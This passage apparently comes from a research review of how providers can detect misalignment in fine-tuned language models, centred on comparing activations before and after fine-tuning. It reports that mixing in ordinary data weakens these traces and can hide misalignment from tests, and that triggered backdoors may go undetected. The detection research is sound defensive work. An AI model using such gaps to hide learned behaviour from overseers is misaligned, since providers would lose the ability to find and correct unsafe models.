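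The agent also had a clear task against which to judge each feature. Text at the edge of an image has nothing to do with a collapsed lung, but it is much harder to list what should be irrelevant to a general assistant's answers. The unwanted concept must also have a feature that the agent can interpret. In the sycophancy experiment, Fel and colleagues asked a language model to describe the sycophancy direction at each layer from the words that activated it most. The descriptions mentioned agreement only in the first eight layers, and in later layers they mentioned things like formatting and boilerplate. An agent relying on these descriptions would probably have missed the direction at layer 17, where the successful penalty acted.

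### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

A provider also has the model as it was before fine-tuning, and can look for whatever has changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a simple way to do this, called the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and take the average difference between their activations at a middle layer:

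$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $j$ is one of the first five token positions and $N$ is 10,000. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning data, but the difference often reveals what those data were about.

There are two main ways to read the difference. The first is to insert it into the model's activations on a short prompt and record which words the model then predicts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments". The second is to add the difference to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model began to recommend high-growth stocks.

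Minder and colleagues gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Most had learned false facts. The others included six with emergent misalignment and one that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

| What the agent could use | Identified the broad objective | Identified it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
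| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the love of cats from the activation differences alone, although the training data contained only numbers. It used the same information to recognise misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the text is about. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the fine-tuned models' activations and reset them to their original values along the direction of the difference. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them.

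Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the traces. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web documents. Even the smallest addition made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the broad topic. Adding only 4,000 documents reduced the traces in Llama 3.2 1B to the level found in an ordinary model, but Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of what they had learned as their traces weakened.

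Random mixing is one of the few defences that require no knowledge of the behaviour, but it can therefore make the behaviour harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* found that it can also hide misalignment from ordinary test questions. A provider that wants both to mix in ordinary data and to compare activations could first train a temporary copy on the customer's data alone, compare its activations with the original model's, and add the ordinary data only in the final run. None of these studies tested this, and it would help less if the customer's own data already covered many subjects, because Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

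The comparison requires an earlier version of the model, which a fine-tuning provider normally has. It need not be the version immediately before fine-tuning. In tests on two models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison used the base model from before chat training. But if the earlier version already has the unwanted behaviour, the difference may not show it.

Someone also has to decide whether the change is harmful. A strong emphasis on investments could come from an honest financial firm or from a dataset of reckless advice. None of the 33 models had a backdoor that depended on a trigger, so the success rates do not show whether the method would find one. Random web text would rarely contain the trigger, so the comparison could reveal the backdoor only if training had also changed the model's activations on ordinary text.
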